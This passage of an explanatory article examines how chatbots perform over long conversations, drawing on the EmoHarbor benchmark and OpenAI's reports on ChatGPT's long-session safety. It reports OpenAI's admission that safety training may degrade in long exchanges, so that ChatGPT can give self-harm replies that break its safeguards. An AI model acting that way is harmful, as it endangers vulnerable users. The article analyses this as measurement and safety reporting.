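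*EmoHarbor* (2026) shows the effect more clearly because its users are simulated and can quit. Models offered emotional support for up to 15 turns, and the simulated users often ended the conversation early, mainly because the support wasn't helping. The scores of one model, Doubao-Pro, declined only slightly in the conversations it completed, so an analyst who saw only those conversations would overestimate its steadiness. But its replies became markedly more repetitive and formulaic with each turn, which a real user might notice even if the advice still sounded reasonable.

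Turn counts can also overstate how demanding a conversation is. Over a third of the later user messages that Huang and colleagues examined were self-contained, so a 20-turn log may contain several short, unrelated conversations.

### What OpenAI reports about long sessions

*The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget in November 2026, still listed losing track of instructions in long conversations among ChatGPT's main weaknesses. OpenAI can observe far more real conversations than any public archive contains, but its most specific statements about long conversations concern safety rather than everyday accuracy.

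OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It explained that ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This resembles the loss of a standing rule set by the user, except that the model learned this rule in training. OpenAI did not report how often this happens or describe how the late replies read.

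Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in a test of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

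A model that already gives safe responses 95 percent of the time can't improve by 50 percent, so the two results must come from different tests. In the newer scenarios, danger becomes clear only gradually, and the model has to connect a harmless-looking request with something the user wrote much earlier. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI published no starting score, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. All these tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower.

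The May update also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Şenol expected this kind of model-written record to work less well than an exact ledger.
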